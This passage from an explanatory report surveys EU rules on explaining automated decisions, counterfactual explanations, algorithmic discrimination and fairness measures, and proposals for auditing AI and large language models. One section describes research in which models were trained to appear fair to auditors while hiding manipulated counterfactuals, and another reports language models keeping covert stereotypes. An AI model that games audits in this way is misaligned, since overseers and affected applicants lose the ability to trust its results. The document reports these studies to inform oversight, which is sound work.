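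This right applies even if the computer didn't decide alone, so it could help the applicant whose score a bank employee weighed against other evidence. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply whenever the GDPR right does. BEUC also argues that the reasoning in CK's case should govern Article 86, and that an explanation should contain enough information for a consumer to spot breaches of the AI Act and complain to a regulator. No EU guidelines had settled this when BEUC wrote the paper.

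Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A few days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The text of the amendment on EUR-Lex gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone started on the original date.

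However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can rely on Article 86 before then. A consumer group could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed the article if they had wanted to. Both readings are reasonable, so a rejected applicant would be unwise to depend on Article 86 alone until a court chooses between them.

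The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts users of high-risk systems that were already in service before the new starting date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But read literally, the exemption means a private lender could keep an old scoring program unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under the AI Act.

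For now, the GDPR matters more, but it may also change. A second draft law, which would amend the GDPR, was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*. The European Commission's original draft would let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A broad reading of "abuse" could weaken the right to an explanation, which now depends on the right of access.

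### Counterfactual explanations

Neither law prescribes a method of explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed one that they hoped companies would adopt voluntarily. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have approved it if she earned £45,000. Wachter and her colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

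Suppose a lender scores each applicant as 0.5 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 2 × missed payments, and the pass mark is 15. An applicant who earns £28,000 and has missed one payment scores 14 − 2 = 12 and fails.

To find her counterfactual, a program searches for an altered version of her data that minimises this quantity:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real data, x′ is the altered data, f is the scoring rule and y′ is the score she needs, 15. The left-hand part penalises missing that score. The right-hand part, d, is the distance between her real and altered data, so it penalises large changes. The number λ sets how much the penalty for missing the score counts compared with the distance.

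Measuring distance takes some care, because income and missed payments have different units. The authors divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results. To get the MAD for income, the lender finds the median income in its data, measures how far each person's income is from that median, and takes the median of those gaps. A feature that varies widely between people has a large MAD, so a given change in it counts for less. Let the MAD be 10 for income and 1 for missed payments. Two altered versions of the applicant both pass:

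| Altered data | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income £34,000, one missed payment | 17 − 2 = 15 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Income £30,000, no missed payments | 15 − 0 = 15 | 2/10 + 1/1 = 1.2 |

The version with the higher income is nearer, so the lender tells her, "If you had earned £34,000, you would have passed." She needs three more points, and each adds 0.2 units of distance if it comes from higher income or 0.5 if it comes from fewer missed payments, so no passing version is nearer than the one that changes only her income.

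The scaling affects which change the program picks. Without it, the distances would be 6 and 3, and the program would pick the clean payment record instead. If the lender then recorded income in pounds rather than thousands, the distances would be 6,000 and 2,001, even though nothing about the applicant had changed.

The program also needs a value for λ. If λ is 1, it returns an income of £33,800 and a score of 14.9, because the last £200 adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. The applicant would still fail. If λ is 100, the program returns £33,998. The authors therefore keep raising λ until the score is close enough to the target.

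This search is unnecessary for a two-term formula, but it also works on a neural network that no human can follow. It resembles the way researchers make "adversarial" images, in which tiny changes to the pixels cause a program to mistake one object for another. A useful explanation, however, has to change a few things that a person can recognise, rather than thousands of pixels by an invisible amount. The MAD distance favours changes to a few features because it adds up absolute differences.

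The researchers tested the method on a model that predicted American law students' grades from their earlier marks, admission test scores and race. For some Black students, the counterfactual changed their race as well as their test score. Students can't change their race, but the result would be strong evidence in a complaint.

The method also reveals little about the rest of the model, which makes it attractive to companies that want to keep their models secret. In 2018 Google built a version into its What-If Tool, which lets a developer pick one case and find the most similar case in the data that got a different result. Microsoft researchers later released a free program for generating counterfactuals, and Wachter's Oxford profile has listed IBM, Accenture and Vodafone among the companies that adopted the idea. The idea has influenced engineers, but most of these tools are for people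 who build and check models, so their popularity is weak evidence that rejected applicants ever see a counterfactual. The suggestion in CK's case, to tell her how far different data would have changed her result, may help applicants more. It is very close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, though the judgment cites no academic work.

### Which counterfactual, and can anyone trust it?

The applicant could pass with a higher income, or with a smaller rise in income and a clean record. If the model uses 50 features, there might be thousands of such combinations, and the lender decides which of them she hears about. The original paper recognised this and suggested offering several. Russell's *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) presents a method for finding varied sets of explanations. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan did similar work in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers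 through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), which describes the Microsoft program.

Even with a longer list, the lender still decides what goes on it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), argued that the spread of a feature in the data doesn't show how hard it is for someone to change. In the example, a £6,000 pay rise counts as half the distance of a £2,000 rise combined with a clean record, but a nurse on a fixed pay scale might find the £6,000 rise harder to get. The MAD also fails if more than half of a lender's customers have never missed a payment, which is likely, because the MAD for missed payments is then zero and the program can't divide by it.

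Some counterfactuals describe changes that a person can't make. The applicant can't undo a missed payment or become younger. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu restricted the search to changes that a person could actually make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera pointed out in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that changing one thing often changes others. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, she'll have spent less time with her employer, and a lender that also scores job stability may reject her again. They proposed using a causal model of how the features affect one another to find the best action. This is better in principle, but few lenders have such a model. The lender might also change its scoring rule before she reapplies with her £34,000.

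These objections mainly weaken the case for using counterfactuals as advice. A person contesting a decision can learn a lot from a change she could never make, as the law students' example shows, so a program that hides every unchangeable feature could also hide discrimination.

Manipulation is more serious because it also affects people's ability to contest a decision. Common methods of searching for a counterfactual explanation adjust a person's data step by step, and a tiny change to the starting data can lead to a very different result. Slack, Hilgard, Lakkaraju and Singh, in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), trained models to exploit this. The models looked fair when an auditor compared how much two groups would have to change to pass. But after a slight, deliberate change to the data of one group's members, the search found much smaller changes that would let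 them pass. In tests on loan and violent-crime data, the required change was up to 20 times smaller for some groups.

Anyone can check that £34,000 is the nearest passing income under the lender's two-term model. But if the lender uses a neural network, which is the kind of system the method is meant for, the applicant has to trust both the model and the search that produced the counterfactual. A counterfactual is therefore much more useful if a regulator or independent auditor can test the system behind it.

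### A right to reasonable inferences

Even an accurate counterfactual doesn't address whether the lender should have used that information at all. Suppose the lender notices that an applicant often shops online at 3 a.m. and infers that she is likely to miss payments. It could truthfully tell her that she would have been approved if she had shopped in the afternoon. She would understand the decision but still have good reason to object to the lender using her shopping hours to make it.

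Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gave people considerable control over the data they supply and much less over what companies conclude from it. In a 2014 case about residence permits, the Court of Justice had held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not the applicant's personal data. In 2017 it accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, but it didn't let candidates use data protection law to correct their answers after the exam. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that data protection law mostly left the question of whether an assessment of someone was sound to other rules.

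Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which organisations use for important decisions and which either damage someone's privacy or reputation or are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. Before using such an inference, the organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

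The lender would have to justify using shopping times at all, explain how they are relevant to loans, and produce evidence that night-time shoppers miss more payments. The applicant could reply that she is a nurse who works nights. Under the GDPR she can already contest a fully automated refusal, but the lender has no general duty to give her this justification beforehand.

The EU has not enacted a right to make a company show that its inferences about a person are reasonable, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has made it easier to find out what those inferences are. In CK's case, the Court treated the credit profile that a firm generates about someone as personal data that the person can ask to see.

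The effect of Wachter and Mittelstadt's test would depend largely on who decides what "reasonable" means. The test combines the factual question of reliability with the moral question of which data are acceptable, and a court may be better placed to judge the moral question than a company with a product to sell. Statistical reliability also can't settle a dispute about one person. As with the retailer's frequent job-changers, a pattern can be real and still be wrong about a particular applicant, who needs a chance to show that it is wrong about her.

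## When is an algorithm discriminatory, and does making it fair help?

A lender can give every rejected applicant an accurate reason and still reject one ethnic group far more often than another. Counterfactual explanations rarely reveal this, because each applicant learns only what would have changed her own result. Someone has to compare groups to find the difference, and then decide whether it is unlawful.

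In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned recruiting software that favoured men for technical jobs. Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan studied an algorithm that guided health care decisions for 70 million people in the United States. It used the cost of care as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed.

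### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination in EU law means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity. Indirect discrimination happens when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, Lufthansa once hired only pilots taller than 1.65 metres. The rule didn't mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men. Most disputes about algorithms are likely to involve indirect discrimination, because a developer can easily delete the column that records an applicant's sex, but her height, job history or shopping habits still indicate it.

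Someone who alleges indirect discrimination has to show that a rule disproportionately harms a protected group, or probably will, compared with other people in a similar situation. The organisation then has to show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim in a proportionate way. For instance, a bank may want to lend only to people who will repay, but a court can ask whether the bank could have predicted repayment in a less discriminatory way.

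EU directives forbid ethnic discrimination at work, in education, in welfare and in the sale of goods and services, but they forbid discrimination by age, religion, disability or sexual orientation only at work. A lender that turns away older customers therefore doesn't breach these directives, though many countries' own laws go further.

Victims may also never find out that they were discriminated against. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, point out that people have usually noticed discrimination by comparing themselves with others, such as a colleague who got a promotion. If a program never shows someone a job advertisement, she can't compare herself with the people who saw it.

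### Why a programmer can't code the legal test

American regulators have used a rule of thumb since 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's, they treat the gap as a warning sign. A programmer can code this test in one line. Wachter and colleagues looked for an equivalent in European case law and didn't find one.

The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a rule was indirectly discriminatory when 80% of the people it affected were women, and in two cases about part-time workers the figures were about 87% and 88%. One of the Court's advisers thought 60% would probably be "quite insufficient". But the Court has said that a smaller gap may be enough if it lasts for a long time. More often it gives no number and uses phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". Sometimes it doesn't need statistics. When a German state gave preference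 to job applicants who had done military service, the Court could see that this disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve.

Courts also have to choose whom to count. In one German case the Court of Justice rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to the whole country. For a job that Amazon advertises online, a court might count everyone who could have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants, and the result could depend on which group it chose.

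Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and think it is mostly good, since the seriousness of a gap depends on the harm, the group and the country's history. A developer who builds a fixed threshold into a program takes over a decision that belongs to a judge, and can pick whichever measure makes the program look best. This is a strong argument against software that claims to certify legal compliance, but a weaker one against using thresholds as alarms, because a company could set one at any level and ask a lawyer to investigate whenever a program crosses it. Wachter and colleagues themselves want an "early warning system" of roughly this sort. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law: Why the Law is not a Decision Tree* (2023), an independent comparison of fairness measures with EU law, finds that judges and computer scientists both often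 leave their moral assumptions unstated.

However, the courts' flexibility has let judges use a test that works badly for minorities. In many sex discrimination cases, they have in effect asked whether women made up a large majority of the people a rule harmed. That works fairly well for women, who are about half the population. But suppose a firm with 100 white and 10 black employees cuts the pay of all 10 black employees. It could avoid a black majority among those affected by cutting the pay of 10 white employees too. Similarly, a ban on beards at work would exclude every Sikh man who keeps one for religious reasons, but on British figures Sikhs would be only about 2% of the men it excluded.

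### Conditional demographic disparity

In a 1999 case, the Court of Justice described a better method, considering both the people who gain from a rule and those who lose. Wachter and colleagues took this as the courts' own "gold standard" and looked for a statistical measure to match it.

Demographic disparity is a group's share of the rejected minus its share of the accepted. A positive number means the group does worse than others. Conditional demographic disparity is the average of this figure across subgroups of people who are alike in some legitimate respect, weighted by subgroup size. In symbols, it is (1/n) Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ, where n is the total number of people, nᵢ is the number in subgroup i and DDᵢ is the disparity in that subgroup.

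Take a university with two departments, each with 100 applicants:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of the rejected | Women's share of the admitted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 0 |
| Department B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 |
| Whole university | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 72 of 120 (60%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 0.25 |

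Across the university, women are 60% of rejected applicants and only 35% of those admitted. But department A admits 60% of both men and women, and department B admits 20% of both. The conditional disparity is (100 × 0 + 100 × 0) ÷ 200 = 0. The whole gap arises because most women apply to department B, which rejects most applicants.

Something similar happened in the 1970s at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants for graduate study and 35% of female ones. In published data from six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. Averaged across departments, those shares were 40% and 42%, a slight advantage for women. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

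The university in the table can say that it treated men and women alike if applicants chose their departments freely and the departments have good reasons for the number of people they take. But if it gives department B few places because it has never valued the subjects that women tend to choose, comparing men and women within each department hides the unfairness that a court ought to examine. A lender faces the same problem with salary. Comparing men and women on equal pay may erase a gap in loan approvals, but part of the pay gap may come from discrimination. We can't settle by arithmetic whether salary is an acceptable reason for the difference in approvals. Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts to decide which factor to account for and how large a gap is too large.

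Ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 possible subgroups, so most of the university's 200 applicants would have nobody to compare themselves with. Averaging can also hide disparities. If one department has a disparity of 0.2 against women and another of the same size has one of 0.2 against men, the average is 0. The measure also requires data on people's sex or ethnicity, which European privacy law discourages collecting. The authors acknowledge this last difficulty, and they don't claim that the measure can show whether a disparity is illegal.

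Amazon built the measure into SageMaker Clarify, its bias-testing tool. Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who was helping to develop the tool, came across the Oxford paper while reviewing the literature, according to Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*. Clarify calculates conditional demographic disparity for both a model's training data and its predictions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software* (2021) called the test new, although the paper credits Faisal Kamiran and colleagues with proposing it in 2013. The Oxford paper added the legal argument for the test and the idea of reporting the size of a gap instead of a pass or fail. Russell had joined Amazon by the time it announced the adoption, so the endorsement was not entirely independent. Amazon's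 cloud business, AWS, closed Clarify to new customers in the summer of 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*.

### Measures that keep old biases

Conditional demographic disparity doesn't measure whether each decision was correct. Many other fairness measures compare how often a program makes mistakes about each group, but a "mistake" here usually means a disagreement with past data, which may itself be unfair.

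Suppose the retailer from the earlier hiring example had 100 male and 100 female employees who were equally good at their jobs, and its managers rated 50 of the men and 30 of the women as good. A program that predicts these ratings perfectly will pick 50 men and 30 women. It makes no mistakes about either group, so it passes any test that compares error rates.

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a 2021 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, used this idea to sort fairness measures into two classes. A measure is "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor of the past data always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if a perfect predictor can fail it. Equal selection rates are bias transforming, because the retailer's program fails that measure by picking 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The paper classed 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving and the other seven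 as bias transforming. The review listed definitions that researchers had proposed, so these numbers don't show which measures companies use.

They connect the two classes to two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike. Substantive equality, which they argue is the ultimate aim of EU law, also requires correcting for groups' different starting positions. Their main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 when the pandemic stopped pupils from sitting their final school exams. It was designed to adjust pupils' grades to match their schools' past results, so an excellent pupil at a school with a weak record could lose the grade she deserved. The authors say that poorer and ethnic minority pupils suffered most. After a public outcry, pupils got the grades their teachers had predicted.

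Companies can still use bias-preserving measures. But if a company relies on one to make decisions where inequality is known and unjustified, the authors think claimants may have a prima facie case of discrimination, and the company may then have to justify itself.

Preserving the pattern in the data is sometimes right. If one group has more cancer than another, a test that flags equal shares of both will either miss patients or wrongly flag healthy people. Wachter and colleagues accept this when the data record a known fact, such as the result of a biopsy. Loan repayment is a harder case, because a bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Transforming a bias carries its own legal risks. A bank that lowers the pass mark for women treats men less favourably because of their sex, and EU law permits such positive action only within limits.

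The classification also can't settle some of the best-known disputes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, of wrongly rating Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally can't meet both standards. Both standards are bias preserving, so a court would need another reason to choose between them.

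### Making things equal by making them worse

Suppose a test detects 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 80% in another. A hospital could equalise the detection rates by lowering the first to 80%. Among every 1,000 people with cancer in the first group, the test would miss 200 instead of 100, and nobody in the second group would be better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that ordinary fairness software does it routinely. Developers usually set such software to find the most accurate model that treats groups equally by some measure. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only a little, since the prediction may well have been wrong anyway. The software therefore keeps the most accuracy by changing uncertain predictions in both groups. It moves some patients in the worse-served group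 from "low risk" to "high risk", which finds more cancers. It also moves some in the better-served group from "high risk" to "low risk", and some of those patients will lose the scan that would have saved them. Closing the whole gap by helping only the worse-served group would mean changing predictions made with greater confidence, which reduces accuracy more.

The authors ran tutorial examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard data about income and credit. In each case the software improved results for the worse-off group and worsened them for the better-off group. A developer might not notice the harm, because fairness reports often give only the gap between groups. If one group starts at 80% and the other at 90%, and the gap then closes to zero, the report doesn't show whether the lower figure rose or the higher one fell.

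These tests show how easily levelling down can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it harms real patients or applicants. The authors also made Fairlearn's models more complex than the tutorial did, so that they could tell the groups apart. An image recognition study they cite, by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, found that most of the fairness methods it tested narrowed the gap but lowered the average detection rate for every group.

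Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that aren't needed for someone else to gain. That makes their argument stronger for medical tests than for hiring. A retailer with 20 vacancies can't hire more women without hiring fewer men, so the women's gain depends on the men's loss. A hospital with few scanners may face a similar choice.

They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the hospital required the test to detect at least 85% of cancers in each group, the first group could stay at 90%, and the test would find 50 more of every 1,000 cancers in the second group. But more of the healthy people in that group would have unnecessary scans. They admit that there is no objective point at which the number of unnecessary scans becomes too high, so somebody still has to choose the minimum.

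The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro, who proposed one of the most popular equality measures in 2016, argued that strict equality shifts the burden of bad predictions from the disadvantaged group to the organisation using the program. The organisation can respond by collecting better data. A hospital that can't use its 90% test on anyone until it works equally well for everyone has a strong incentive to improve it, whereas a minimum of 85% gives the hospital no reason to improve the test beyond that. This is a reasonable argument for loans, where the bank loses money on bad predictions. It works badly for cancer, because the patients whose tumours the test misses suffer most of the harm while the hospital improves its data. Aiming to help the worst-served group wasn't new either. *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, by Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro,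 had set out a method for doing so in 2020.

Philosophers were arguing about levelling down long before fairness software existed. Derek Parfit objected that people who value equality for its own sake seem committed to saying that if some people are blind, it would be in one way better for everyone to be blind. Larry Temkin accepts that conclusion. He thinks equality has some value even when it benefits nobody, but he doesn't want to blind anyone, because other things matter too. An egalitarian like Temkin could therefore reject the 80% test as firmly as Mittelstadt does. The harder disagreement is about the minimum rate. A public hospital that knowingly offers one ethnic group a worse test may be treating that group's members as second-class citizens, even if the test meets the minimum.

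### Groups that the law doesn't recognise

All these measures require somebody to name the groups first. The night-time shoppers in the earlier example, whom a lender marked down, are not a protected group. Neither the measures nor the directives will help them unless they are mostly women, say, or mostly from one ethnic minority. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life-changing decisions* gives the example of job applicants who do worse because of the web browser they used.

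Discrimination law has often protected characteristics that people can't change, such as skin colour. Brand (2022) notes in *AI and anti-discrimination law* that groups such as dog owners and video gamers don't fit that idea, since anyone can give up a dog or a game. Wachter (2022) replies in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that such traits can be unchangeable in practice. An applicant who doesn't know that her browser counts against her can't switch to another, and by the time she finds out, the program may be using a different trait. Some groups that programs create have no name, so their members can't recognise each other or campaign together. Wachter proposes treating this loss of control as a harm in its own right and examines three ways of extending the law to cover it.

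The proposal addresses a real gap, but its limits are unclear. Every scoring program puts somebody at a disadvantage, and a lender has to use some information. Wachter's reasoning works better as a test of the criteria a program uses than as a list of new protected groups. Under such a test, a lender could consider missed payments, which applicants know about and can mostly control, but not which browser they use. This would come close to the right to reasonable inferences that she had already proposed with Mittelstadt. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open-ended list of forbidden grounds for discrimination, which might leave room for new groups, but it mainly binds public bodies. The directives that bind private lenders and employers have closed lists.

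### Language models

Language models can detect a person's group without anyone stating it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), gave models text in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudiced statements. When asked indirectly, for instance to pair names with words, the models still linked groups with stereotypes. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the results are a good reason not to judge a model by whether it makes offensive remarks.

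An employer that uses a language model to sort CVs can measure conditional demographic disparity as it would for any other program, because some applicants pass and others fail. A chatbot that gives career advice doesn't accept or reject anybody, and each person who asks usually sees only one answer, so researchers have to create the comparison themselves. They can, for example, send the same question hundreds of times, changing only the name, and check whether the chatbot recommends different jobs.

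## How do they want AI to be audited and regulated?

The OII's researchers broadly agree that the law should impose duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, with procedures that let somebody check whether they have met those duties. Without such rules, a company that tests its own hiring program for bias can choose the tests and keep the results to itself. Floridi values voluntary ethics as an addition to law, not a substitute for it, and Mittelstadt doubts that principles achieve much without law. The researchers agree less about who should do the checking. Floridi and Taddeo helped write a procedure that companies can use to audit themselves, whereas Wachter wants outsiders to do the auditing.

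### capAI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft required the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, to carry out a "conformity assessment" beforehand to show that the system met the law's requirements. Most providers could do this themselves, but the draft gave them little practical guidance. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), a team that included Taddeo and researchers from Oxford's business school, wrote *capAI* to provide that guidance.

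capAI is a checklist of 40 items that follows an AI system from design to retirement. It specifies who should answer each item and what evidence to give. Suppose the firm that sells the retailer its hiring program works through the list.

The design stage has nine items. A senior manager states the values that will guide the firm's AI, publishes them and names someone to uphold them. The project manager then records what the program is for, checks that purpose against the values, estimates the program's environmental impact and sets performance criteria. Setting the criteria early helps because a team under pressure may otherwise choose criteria that the program already meets.

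The development stage has 11 items. The project manager documents the training data and checks whether they are accurate, complete and representative. If managers gave women lower ratings for the same work, the firm should find out during this check. The firm also checks that it has complied with data protection law, assesses whether the model is fair and explainable, and records how well the model performs in training.

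Evaluation has another 11. A data scientist tries the program on CVs it hasn't seen, tests how it handles extreme values and protected characteristics such as sex, and looks for patterns in its mistakes. The firm then plans the release and checks that the program still meets its criteria in real use.

Programs often get worse after release because the world changes. For example, applicants may start writing their CVs with a chatbot, so that employers can no longer learn much about a person from a well-written CV. The seven items for operation therefore require a plan for monitoring the data and the model, regular reviews, and a way for users to complain and get problems fixed. The last two items, for retirement, cover the risks of switching the program off, including what happens to its data and to other systems that depend on it.

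The firm keeps the full answers private, though it may have to produce them in a legal dispute. A summary goes into a public EU database. A one-page scorecard for customers is optional.

capAI would catch a lot of carelessness, since a firm can't easily document a test that it never ran. But most items ask whether the firm has defined, recorded or addressed something, and the firm itself sets the standard that its program has to meet. The project manager, who wants the project to succeed, answers 15 of the 40 items, more than anyone else. The authors say that auditors need independence from a company's day-to-day management, but they accept a special unit inside the company. Their sample scorecard describes an imaginary shopping recommender. It lists fairness among the company's values and discloses that the system uses customers' gender and age, but a customer couldn't tell from it whether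 the system treats men and women equally well.

There is little public evidence of how many companies have used capAI. The *Assessment* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu reports only that firms were helping to validate it. capAI was written for the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which legislators later changed considerably. Providers can now use newer guidance, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) and a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

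### Three audits for one language model

capAI begins by asking what a system is for. A general language model has no single purpose, and its developer may not know what other companies will build with it. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, therefore proposed three linked audits: one of the developer, one of the model and one of each important product built on it. Floridi and Hannah Rose Kirk, also of the OII, were the other authors. Suppose a developer trains a model, and the hiring firm uses it to summarise CVs for recruiters.

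In the governance audit, outside auditors check how the developer manages risks, document how it built and tested the model, and work out who is responsible for what. They need access to staff, premises and internal documents. They might discover that the developer's licence lets customers use the model for hiring, although nobody has tested it for that. This audit is good at finding weak controls on misuse and careless handling of personal data, but it reveals little about how the model will treat a particular job applicant.

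The model audit comes before release. Auditors get the same technical access as the developer and test at least four things: how well the model performs, how it copes with unexpected or hostile inputs, whether it leaks its training data, and how truthful it is. One test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions on subjects such as health and politics. A model that answers 735 of them truthfully scores 90%, but it may still be unreliable on a narrower subject such as foreign nursing qualifications. Discrimination is also hard to find in a model audit, because it depends on how people use the model. A tendency to associate nursing with women might do little harm in a crossword helper but a lot in a hiring program.

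In the application audit, auditors examine the hiring program itself. They ask whether its purpose is legal and whether the developer intended the model for such a use. Then they study its effects, before release and continuously afterwards. They usually need only its inputs and outputs, so they can test it by submitting the same CV under different names. Suppose the program passes, but six months later its records show that it writes less favourable summaries for people who trained abroad. The hiring firm has to fix or withdraw it. The developer should also receive the records and use them to improve the model and its documentation, and auditors should check that it did so in the next governance audit. Without that last step, other firms could build the same fault into their products.

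Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that audits have limits. A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests, and it becomes less informative once developers aim for a high score. Audits also can't address some harms. If the hiring program works perfectly and the retailer dismisses half its recruiters, the remedy has to come from politics.

They also leave open who should do the auditing, listing private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, charities and international organisations as candidates. This is a serious gap, because a private auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports that scholars have made a similar complaint about the private bodies that assess some systems under the Act.

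Jonas Schuett worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute and studies risks from advanced AI. Mökander did part of the research on a paid fellowship there, and the authors thank Anders Sandberg, one of the Future of Humanity Institute's best-known researchers, for his help. They also argue that auditors need deep access to companies, especially "from an AI safety perspective", because auditors should examine risky projects that a company would rather not discuss in public. By early 2023, then, people from both fields had agreed that independent outsiders should inspect the developer, test the model before release and monitor what happens afterwards. People who disagree about extinction can use this method too, though they may want auditors to test for different things.

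### Wachter's criticism of the AI Act

Mökander and colleagues complained that the draft AI Act included nothing like their governance and model audits. The final Act of 2024 added duties for general-purpose models but left most of the checking to the developers. *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (Wachter, 2024) blames lobbying by technology companies and some governments for this and other weaknesses.

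She first criticizes self-assessment. The firm that sells the hiring program can do its own assessment, attach the CE mark showing compliance with EU law, and start selling without anyone's approval. It doesn't have to publish the assessment. A provider in a high-risk area can even decide that its system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The hiring program probably wouldn't qualify for this exception, since systems that profile people always count as high-risk, but a program that only sorted CVs by job title might.

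Wachter overstates her point when she calls selling without approval unusual for the EU, because makers of toasters and many other household appliances certify their own products too. The comparison still helps her case, because self-assessment is riskier when the victims don't know that anything went wrong. People notice when a toaster catches fire, but a rejected applicant can't see that a program marked her down unfairly.

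She also objects to how the EU fills in the Act's details. For example, the Act requires providers to examine their data for bias but doesn't define bias or specify how much is acceptable. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing more detailed rules, and the law presumes that a provider who follows the official standards has complied. Industry supplies most members of the relevant working groups, while civil society organisations can observe but not vote. Companies can therefore help to write the rules and then certify that they have followed them. Engineers have also been asked to settle moral questions that judges have deliberately left open, such as how large a gap between groups is too large.

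The third weakness is in the rules for general-purpose models. All providers have to document how they trained and tested their models. Only those whose models pose "systemic risks" also have to evaluate and reduce those risks, try to make the model misbehave, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risks when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Wachter points out that smaller models also produce bias and falsehoods, and asks what happens if a developer uses a large model to make a small one. In 2024 she expected the threshold to cover only GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1. Developers have since trained many more models above it, so its narrow reach is less of a problem now. But she is right that the amount of computing used in training is a better measure of a model's size than of its harmfulness.

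She thinks these rules rely too much on disclosure, and compares them to telling villagers that their well contains lead and letting them buy filters. She would rather limit how much lead is allowed. Her remedies include outside audits, clear minimum standards, and a presumption that data are biased until the provider shows otherwise. At one point she writes that the Act offers no route to compulsory outside assessment, but later notes that the Commission can change the assessment rules through "delegated acts". The later passage is correct, because Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring programs and most other high-risk uses without a new law.

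### Liability and the new timetable

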